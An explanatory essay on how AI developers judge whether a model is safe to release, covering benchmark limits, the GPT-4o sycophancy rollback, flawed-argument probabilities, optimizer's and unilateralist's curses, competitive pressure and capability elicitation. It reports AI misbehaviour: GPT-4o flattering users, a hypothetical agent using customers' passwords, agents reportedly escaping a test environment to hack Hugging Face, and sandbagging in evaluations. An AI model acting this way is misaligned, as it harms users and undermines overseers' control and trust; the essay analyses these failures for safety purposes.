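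Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models that ranked high on one test of refusal or bias often ranked average or below on another test of supposedly the same thing. BBQ, a popular bias test, has items like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests, so a developer that improved its model's reasoning might report that it had reduced the model's bias. Desai and colleagues leave open whether the tests are badly made, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. If it does, no single score can support a general claim about bias.

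Many benchmark results also look more precise than they are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such problems, cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Even a good test of the right danger measures only how a model behaves under test conditions. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, and real users' requests differ from test prompts in content and frequency. Yu and colleagues suggest partly correcting for this by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. In their example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. People made hateful requests nearly three times as often as requests about self-harm, so the model would give about six times as many harmful answers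 to hateful requests. This correction still assumes that the model refuses real requests as reliably as test prompts, which may not be true.

The premise that nothing important is missing is the hardest to support, because a tester would have to look for something nobody has thought of. The missing item might be a new danger, a fact about the users, or an interaction between changes that are harmless separately. Only 2 of the 210 benchmarks were designed to discover entirely unforeseen risks. Every developer has to stop looking at some point and then rely on this premise with little evidence.

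### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gave a frank account of how this had happened.

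In post-training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, which reflect qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The balance between these signals shapes the model's behaviour.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of customer feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

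The company then reviewed the combined model. The automated tests, especially those of behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process did not include a test for it.

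OpenAI therefore had to choose between acting on favourable metrics and acting on an unease that nobody had measured. It launched the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), suggests that the warning before the launch was more specific than a vague feeling. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had already set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees said that trial users were more likely to return to the new version every day, which had become an important measure for the product team.

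By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

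No test in the launch process looked for sycophancy, but that gap alone doesn't explain why OpenAI was confident. Its confidence came largely from the user trial, which showed that people liked the answers. OpenAI wrongly took this as evidence that the answers were good for them. In experiments described in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than others. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' approval, which the trial then measured, so the sycophancy introduced in training would tend to improve the trial's results.

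According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version that OpenAI restored in the rollback was sycophantic too, but OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused or how much sycophancy contributed, but they do show another gap in coverage. OpenAI's investigators had been looking for things like fraud and foreign influence operations, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. OpenAI later acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, so good results in short tests would not have carried over to people who talked to ChatGPT for hours.

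OpenAI's testers were judging something the trial could not measure, so the good trial result was no reason to dismiss their unease. But this one case does not show that companies should trust testers' instincts over statistics. OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and if they felt uneasy about most of them, blocking every such launch would have stopped many harmless updates.

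### The chance that the argument is wrong

A developer cannot be certain that its premises are true, but it can allow for the chance that one of them is false. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) sets out the mathematics for doing this with risks that are very unlikely and very serious. When an expert calculates that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, that is the probability given that the expert's argument is sound. The chance that the argument contains a mistake is usually far greater than one in a billion.

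Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so a catastrophe can happen in two ways: with a sound argument or with a flawed one. The probability of each is the chance of being in that situation multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that situation. Adding them gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given that A is true. The expert has estimated only P(X | A).

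Suppose Lathe's developer calculates a 1 in a million risk that the model will help cause an enormous disaster, but there is a 1% chance that the argument behind this figure is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10 in a million (1% of 1 in 1,000). The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the developer's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the original calculation would hardly change it. If the developer cut its estimate to 1 in 10 million, the total would still be about 10 in a million.

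A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flaws don't warrant retraction. They distinguish three kinds of flaw: the background theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something relevant, or the calculation may contain a slip. Slips are common even in careful work. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Yu and colleagues' table of corrected risks seems to contain a slip too, because its results for violent and sexual requests can be reproduced only if the two frequencies are swapped.

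The safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, had a more serious flaw. Some people feared the machine might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, more than a million times the limit it was meant to establish.

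After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, found a gap in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied on the fact that natural collisions have not destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be here to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and put the risk even lower, at under 1 in a trillion per year. The original conclusion was probably right, but the people who relied on it had been more confident than the original argument justified.

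The same reasoning explains why passing more tests can increase a developer's confidence much faster than it should. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Lathe has a serious fault, and each round of tests independently misses such a fault one time in 20. After two clean rounds, a developer that trusts this miss rate will put the chance of a fault at about 0.06%. But if there is also a 10% chance that every round looks for the wrong thing and would miss the fault, the chance of a fault is about 2.5%, forty times as high, and further clean rounds can't bring it below 2.4%.

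An argument with different premises can support a conclusion much more than repeating the same tests. Ord and colleagues cite a later safety report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva. Established theories imply that any black hole the machine made would evaporate at once. A second argument in the report applies even if those theories are wrong, because black holes dangerous enough to consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. For both arguments to fail, physicists would have to be wrong about two fairly different things. OpenAI's testers provided this kind of check on GPT-4o by judging its answers directly instead of counting how many people approved of them.

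### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the fallout made nearby islanders gravely ill, and the authorities had to evacuate 236 of them. It also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September, possibly as a result. Their boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, but the US Navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, so being outside it was not good evidence of safety.

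Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo as their main example of a flawed model, but Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that the usual explanation of the flaw is false. According to that explanation, which Ord and colleagues share with many histories of the bomb, the designers understood the theory but left out the reactions of lithium-7, one component of the fuel, which supplied most of the energy. Bates and Chadwick work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Calculations with its modern software showed that lithium-7 contributed little to the explosion, and a colleague at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results with separate software. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in how they represented the behaviour of the materials, but think the real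 reason for the error may never be fully understood.

This correction removes one detail from Ord and colleagues' example but does not undermine their point. Some of the world's leading physicists, knowing the stakes, made a prediction in their own field that was wrong by a factor of more than two, and the accepted explanation of the mistake was also wrong. AI developers may similarly misunderstand the causes of their own failures. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update was an early assessment, and a company that misidentifies the cause of a bad release may try to fix the wrong thing.

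### Whether doubt would block every decision

Both Price and Ord et al. consider the objection that no developer could ever justify releasing anything if every safety argument might be flawed.

 

The formula matters only when the stated risk is tiny and the possible loss is enormous. Suppose Lathe would save its customers $400 million worth of work, as before, and the possible disaster would cost $20 billion. Raising the risk from 1 to 11 in a million raises the expected loss from $20,000 to $220,000, which makes no difference to the decision. If the disaster were a pandemic costing $50 trillion, the expected loss would rise from $50 million to $550 million, which is more than the $400 million benefit, and the release would no longer look worthwhile.

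The result also depends on how dangerous the release would be if the argument failed. If that risk were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 1.1 in a million. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but nobody can suggest how it would, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so. A sceptic who wants to block a release therefore needs a plausible account of how it would cause harm. Lathe's critics could easily give one for break-ins, but would have more trouble with earthquakes.

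This is also the weakest part of the method, since people usually have very little idea what the risk would be if their argument failed. Two reasonable people could choose figures that differ by a factor of a hundred and reach opposite decisions. They can't settle their disagreement with the formula, but they can use it to find which number they disagree about.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, adds that the standard of proof should depend on how much harm each error would do. Emergency departments admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than admitting someone unnecessarily. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. By the same reasoning, a developer would demand stronger arguments where false reassurance could be catastrophic and accept weaker ones where the main danger is a false alarm.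 A developer that is nearly certain a release would be disastrous may also be mistaken, and allowing for that possibility would lower its estimate of the risk.

### How warning signs become routine

Organisations also get used to flaws they can see. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

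Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the elastic seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Price recounts that on the day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, argued for hours that launching would be too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it was aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

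Vaughan's explanation begins years before that argument. Engineers found damage to the seals after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. They analysed the damage, concluded that the remaining margin was big enough, and approved the next flight. When that shuttle came back safely, the damage began to look normal, and somewhat worse damage later seemed like a small step from what they had already accepted. In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed NASA's rules at each stage. Their mistake was to compare each flight with the last one rather than with the original design.

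The 24 safe shuttle flights before the Challenger accident were weak evidence that the risk was low, as is a run of AI releases without a disaster. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79%, so the record gave little reason to prefer an estimate a thousand times lower.

Something similar could happen with Lathe. The first time it uses a password it found in a customer's files, the developer investigates, finds no harm, and lists the behaviour as a known issue. By the tenth time, staff close the report without reading the logs. Nobody has decided that Lathe may use other people's passwords, but the company now treats this as ordinary behaviour and will use it as the baseline for its next safety judgement.

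OpenAI's report on the July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, found that OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Many odd results are harmless, and a developer that stopped work for every one of them would release very little. It can reasonably relax a standard once it knows why an anomaly occurs and why its cause cannot lead to something worse. NASA's engineers knew from the shuttle's safe returns only that the damage to its seals had not yet been fatal. They studied the damaged seals but did not understand the problem well enough to predict how the seals would behave in the cold.

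## How selection and competition favour mistaken releases

Developers can release too many harmful models even if they all judge their models honestly and are too optimistic only as often as they are too pessimistic. The models that reach the public would still tend to be ones their developers had overrated, because each developer releases the best-looking of several versions, and the most optimistic of several developers releases first. Commercial rivalry further biases developers towards release.

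### The best-looking version

Suppose Lathe's developer has trained three versions of the agent and plans to release the safest. It tests each version and gives it a safety score. The three are actually equally safe and all deserve a score of zero, but each measurement has a standard error of 1, so luck typically moves a score about one point up or down. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three is about 0.85 too high on average, because the company picks the version that had the best luck. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and illustrated it with three equal alternatives.

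The excess grows with the number of candidates and the size of the errors. It is 1.03 with four equal versions and 1.77 with sixteen. In *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents search for better designs, the same effect occurred among agents that built their own models to predict which designs would work.

Choosing the top scorer is still sensible, but trusting its score is a mistake, especially when the company compares that score with a fixed standard. If all three versions really fall one point short of the standard for release, each has a 16% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

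*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in AI systems that try to improve themselves. Small versions of Alibaba's Qwen model rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as maths problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang then tested the results on 600 questions not used in the selection. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the selection used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. After the first round most of the rewrites made the model worse, so there were many chances for a worse version to score higher by luck and be adopted.

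Hu and Tang measured accuracy rather than safety, but a developer selects in the same way when it repairs a model until it passes. If Lathe fails 3 of its 40 safety tests, and the company retrains it several times and reruns the same tests until it passes them all, the perfect score is partly due to luck.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the company would have expected before the test. In the simplest case,

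adjusted score = prior average + w × (measured score − prior average), with w = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is how much versions typically differ in reality and e is the standard error of the test. If s and e are equal, w is one half, and a version that scored two points above average counts as one point above. If the versions hardly differ, w is close to zero and the company should mostly ignore the ranking. The overrating also shrinks when the true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, confirmed after finding an error in their original simulation. The difficulty in practice is that the company has to estimate s as well.

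Keeping some tests back is simpler. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. This works only if the company doesn't retrain the model after seeing the result, because the reserved tests would then become part of the selection. Researchers do not always take this precaution. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) includes a survey of published work in which the researchers behind 11 papers, 21% of the total, held data back to check their predictions but did not use it to evaluate the policy they finally chose.

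### When any one developer can release

Five companies that can each build something like Lathe face a similar problem, because only one of them has to release it. Let the true value of the release be −1, meaning that the harm outweighs the benefit, and let each company estimate this value with a standard error of 1. A company releases its model if its estimate is above zero. One company makes this mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N companies makes it is

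P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance for a single company. With five companies P is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave the problem its name. In its model, a group whose members are unselfish and make unbiased estimates still acts too often, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

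The curse is weak when a release is obviously terrible. At a true value of −3, the chance that any of the five companies goes ahead is under 1%. The curse matters most when the harm is modest compared with the uncertainty about it. Uncertainty about AI is large, so this may include some quite serious harms.

The 58% figure also depends on the companies' errors being independent, which is probably wrong for AI developers. They read the same research, run many of the same benchmarks and hire one another's staff. If half the variance in each estimate came from an error that all five companies shared, the chance of a mistaken release would be about 41%. If all of the variance did, the chance would be 16%, the same as for one company. Shared errors make a mistaken release less likely, but companies can't correct them by consulting one another.

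The model also assumes that one release causes the whole harm. This is often close to the truth for open weights, but a monitored service does harm roughly in proportion to its use, and the developer can withdraw it. The harm may also occur without the release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of withholding open weights, notes that a capability can spread through leaks, theft, independent development or a foreign release, and that even an open release does not reach everyone equally, because people need computing power and expertise to use the weights. If a rival is going to publish an equivalent of Lathe next month, withholding Lathe delays public access to its capabilities by one month. That delay could still be valuable if software companies use it to fix the holes Lathe found.

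### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that the parties pool their evidence and reasoning. Sharing may not settle the disagreement, and it can itself be dangerous. For example, if Lathe's developer showed its rivals exactly how the agent breaks into systems, it would almost certainly teach them to do it.

A company can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, much as a careful bidder at an auction offers less than their estimate of an item's value. It can ask how valuable the release would probably be if every other company had reached a lower estimate. In an example where the values of possible releases average zero and vary as much as the errors do, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that four companies should each wait for an estimate of about 1 before acting. A release worth −1 would then happen about 9% of the time instead of 50%, while a release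 worth +1 would still happen 94% of the time, since only one of the four needs a high enough estimate. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that the curse mainly affects people who ignore their own fallibility.

But all four companies have to raise their standards. If only one does, the chance of the bad release falls from 50% to 42%, and that company loses whatever it would have earned.

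The remaining option is for companies to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. If five companies held a majority vote, they would approve the release worth −1 only 3% of the time. Letting one company decide for all five, chosen by an arbitrary rule such as whose chief executive is tallest, would also lower the chance of release, to 16%. Bostrom and colleagues do not recommend such a rule. They prefer existing laws and institutions where these work, and new agreements where they don't. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, which produced broadly accepted guidelines.

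A vote among AI developers would overrepresent people who favour the technology, because those who thought it was a bad idea may have stopped developing it, or never started, and so would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues make this point in general terms.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the whole idea of conformity because much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of those with access to them presumably thought it wrong. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. The case for a counterweight is much weaker for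 AI, where the existing pressure usually favours acting. Ellsberg faced heavy pressure to stay silent, whereas an AI company usually expects to make money from a release.

The effect reverses when any one party can block a decision. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so a good resolution fails if any one of them misjudges it and vetoes it. If Lathe's developer gave vetoes to five reviewers, each with a standard error of 1, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of them blocked a release with a true value of +1. Adding vetoes therefore reduces false reassurance but also blocks many good releases. A developer with many internal vetoes may release too little even while the industry as a whole releases too much.

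### Shorter tests and earlier deadlines

When companies judge a release, they consider whether it will beat their competitors to market as well as how it will affect everyone. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that this competition was affecting OpenAI's safety tests, based on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the new approach "reckless", and sources attributed the hurry to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

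According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, OpenAI replied that it still put safety first and relied on automated tools and tests of nearly finished models. This is a reasonable answer for tests a computer can run, since automation may get through more questions in a week than people could in months. It is less convincing for slow tests such as the trial of novices in a biology laboratory. The newspaper's sources may also have been unusually unhappy, because satisfied testers have less reason to talk to journalists.

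If shorter testing does mean less evidence, it makes both curses worse. A test with a quarter as many independent questions has twice the standard error. In the example of the five companies, doubling the standard error from 1 to 2 raises each company's chance of wrongly releasing from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one does so from 58% to 84%, even if none of them becomes more reckless.

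Months before OpenAI released some new models, two employees told management that the company was not supervising its tests closely enough, and managers demanded faster testing to meet the planned release dates. These details are second-hand. They come from *Сотрудники OpenAI предупреждали о рисках ИИ, но их проигнорировали* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report in the Russian newspaper МК.

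California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar accusation when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about it. The case centres on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

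Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responds in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. Even if all 80 incidents happened as described, they would show that containment failed but would not explain why. Internal messages about schedules would be much better evidence that competition was to blame. The suit is also mainly about harm during testing, before any decision to release.

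### When a rival releases first

One developer's mistake can also change what others consider acceptable. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to relax its safeguards after a rival's less guarded release. Besides meeting the conditions on overall risk and public disclosure, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective. Its Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' releases when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

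The reasoning behind the clause is sound but incomplete. If burglars can already download an unguarded agent as good as Lathe, strict controls on Lathe inconvenience honest customers and stop few burglaries. But the unilateralist's curse implies that the first company to release is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger, and the clause lets that company's error affect everyone else's standard.

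The requirement to remain more protective than the rival stops a company from making its safeguards weaker than the rival's, but still lets it weaken them a lot. If Lathe's safeguards stopped 95% of attempted misuse and a rival's stopped 50%, Lathe's developer could go down to 55% and still meet the requirement. The condition on overall risk is more protective if the company applies it strictly. But applying it takes judgement, and the extra risk from one more weakly guarded model may look small beside the risk the others have already created. If every company had such a clause, their safeguards could all end up only slightly better than the least careful company's.

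### Calls to slow down

OpenAI slowed some of its work in the second half of 2026 despite competition. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The headline contrasts this with Meta speeding up, which is a reason a company might hesitate to pause alone. In September OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. By November OpenAI was saying that its stricter requirements slowed its releases.

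OpenAI gave something up by making these decisions, so they are better evidence than a speech. But they followed the Hugging Face attack and came amid growing legal and political scrutiny. They show that a company can resist commercial pressure after a very public failure. It is harder to tell whether it would do so because of a worrying test result alone, although withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that it would.

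On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise those limits as safeguards improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI argued that common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind its rivals, and cited its own losses from pausing in September.

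The proposal resembles the group decisions that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, because it would replace each company's private estimate with a shared rule. It would also help careful companies keep their customers. If Lathe's developer delays for two months while its rivals carry on, some customers will leave and may never return, but most of them will stay if every company delays.

The proposal is much less clear about how to measure capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, a rescaled version of the loss that tracks how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting.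 Perplexity would also miss much of what a better scaffold adds, so a developer could stay below a perplexity limit while its agents became considerably more capable. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation on the pace of AI development a few hours earlier. Anthropic had also delayed the pre-training of new models by six weeks, and said this was unrelated to any security incident. By December, two leading companies therefore wanted some kind of common restraint, but they had not yet agreed on a rule that would bind them both.

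### Whether developers exaggerate the danger

Developers can also gain from making AI sound more dangerous than it is. A dangerous model sounds like a powerful one, which may impress investors, and expensive safety rules may keep out smaller competitors. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes a tension between Amodei's calls for a slowdown and Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) addressed the worry about competitors in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* by proposing that mandatory rules apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable models, and not to start-ups. Legislators might not keep the law that narrow.

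Warnings about AI can also lead courts to block beneficial models. On 12 November four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a judge to stop them from developing or releasing new models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the complaint uses comments by Amodei and Elon Musk about AI's potential to destroy civilisation. Florida had already asked another judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states wanted to stop it from building self-improving models unless it could ensure that they shared human values. Because several courts could each halt a developer, a single mistaken order could block a beneficial model, which is the blocking version of the curse. Exaggerated warnings would make such an order more likely. Appeal courts could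 correct some of these mistakes, though slowly.

A company can publicly overstate the danger of AI in general, which usually does it little harm, and still privately understate the danger of the product it hopes to sell next month. Its public warnings are therefore poor evidence of whether its release decisions are too cautious or not cautious enough. The models it withholds are better evidence, because it gives up revenue each time it withholds one.

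## Measuring what a model can do before release

A developer's case for releasing a model usually starts with tests of what the model can do. The developer learns more from a success in these tests than from a failure. If Lathe breaks into a test system, its developer knows that it can do so, but if Lathe fails, the developer knows only that it did not succeed with those instructions, tools and number of attempts.

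A model that fails every attempt in a small test may still succeed if given more attempts. Suppose Lathe attacks one system 20 times and fails every time. If its real chance of success were 10% per attempt, it would still fail all 20 about 12% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. A common rule of thumb is that after n failures in a row, the real success rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is 15% here.

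Even that figure holds only for people who use Lathe exactly as the testers did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that results depend so heavily on which prompts and test items are used that it is hard to show with confidence that a model cannot do something.

### Drawing out a model's best performance

The simplest form of elicitation is a better prompt. Testers can explain the task more clearly, show the model worked examples, or give it longer to reason. They also have to get past refusals, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that can't. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, on written questions about biological threats. The version meant for release scored zero because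 it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse and gave it practice in biology, it scored higher than the experts. A developer that saw only the first score might have concluded that the model had no dangerous knowledge.

Testers can then add a scaffold and tools, such as a web browser or a terminal for running commands. Claude Opus 4.5's much higher score in Claude Code shows how much the scaffold can matter. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, a scaffolded system can also give help that the bare model would withhold. But tools don't always make a difference. When Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a browser for solving hacking puzzles, 74% of the time it did not try to browse, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

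Repeated attempts can also raise a score. A model with a 1% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. Needing that many attempts would hinder some attackers more than others. Someone searching public source code for vulnerabilities on their own computer can fail hundreds of times unnoticed, but an intruder in a company's live network would probably set off an alarm.

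The most expensive step is to train the model further on the dangerous task. Outsiders can do this only if they have the weights or the developer sells further training as a service, so this step matters most for open releases.

An honest developer can reach a false conclusion if it stops testing too early. Suppose Lathe breaks into 3 of the 20 test systems with plain instructions. A better scaffold raises this to 6, allowing 50 attempts per system raises it to 9, and a few weeks of practice on similar systems raises it to 12. If the company had set its threshold for concern at 10 and stopped after improving the scaffold, it would have reported that the model was well below that threshold.

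A developer can put in too much effort, and the right amount depends on whom it is worried about. If the only organisation that could get Lathe to 12 had millions of dollars, its own AI engineers and the ability to break into the systems without Lathe, the higher score would be a poor reason to withhold Lathe from everybody. All these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. Bengio and colleagues mention experiments in which models did worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern known as sandbagging.

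### The evaluation gap

Even thorough elicitation measures performance on a test, and test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. It can hide harm, and it can also make models look better than they are. For instance, a model may have seen the test questions during training, or may pick the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut that wouldn't work on a real problem.

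In one example, researchers trained models to sound warm or empathetic. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores, however, stayed close to those of more reliable models. A company that made its chatbot friendlier and then reran its usual benchmarks would have seen almost nothing wrong, much as happened with GPT-4o.

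Bengio and colleagues infer from this that some harms appear only after release. That seems a little too strong, because the researchers found the errors by testing for them. The example is better evidence that standard benchmarks miss important faults.

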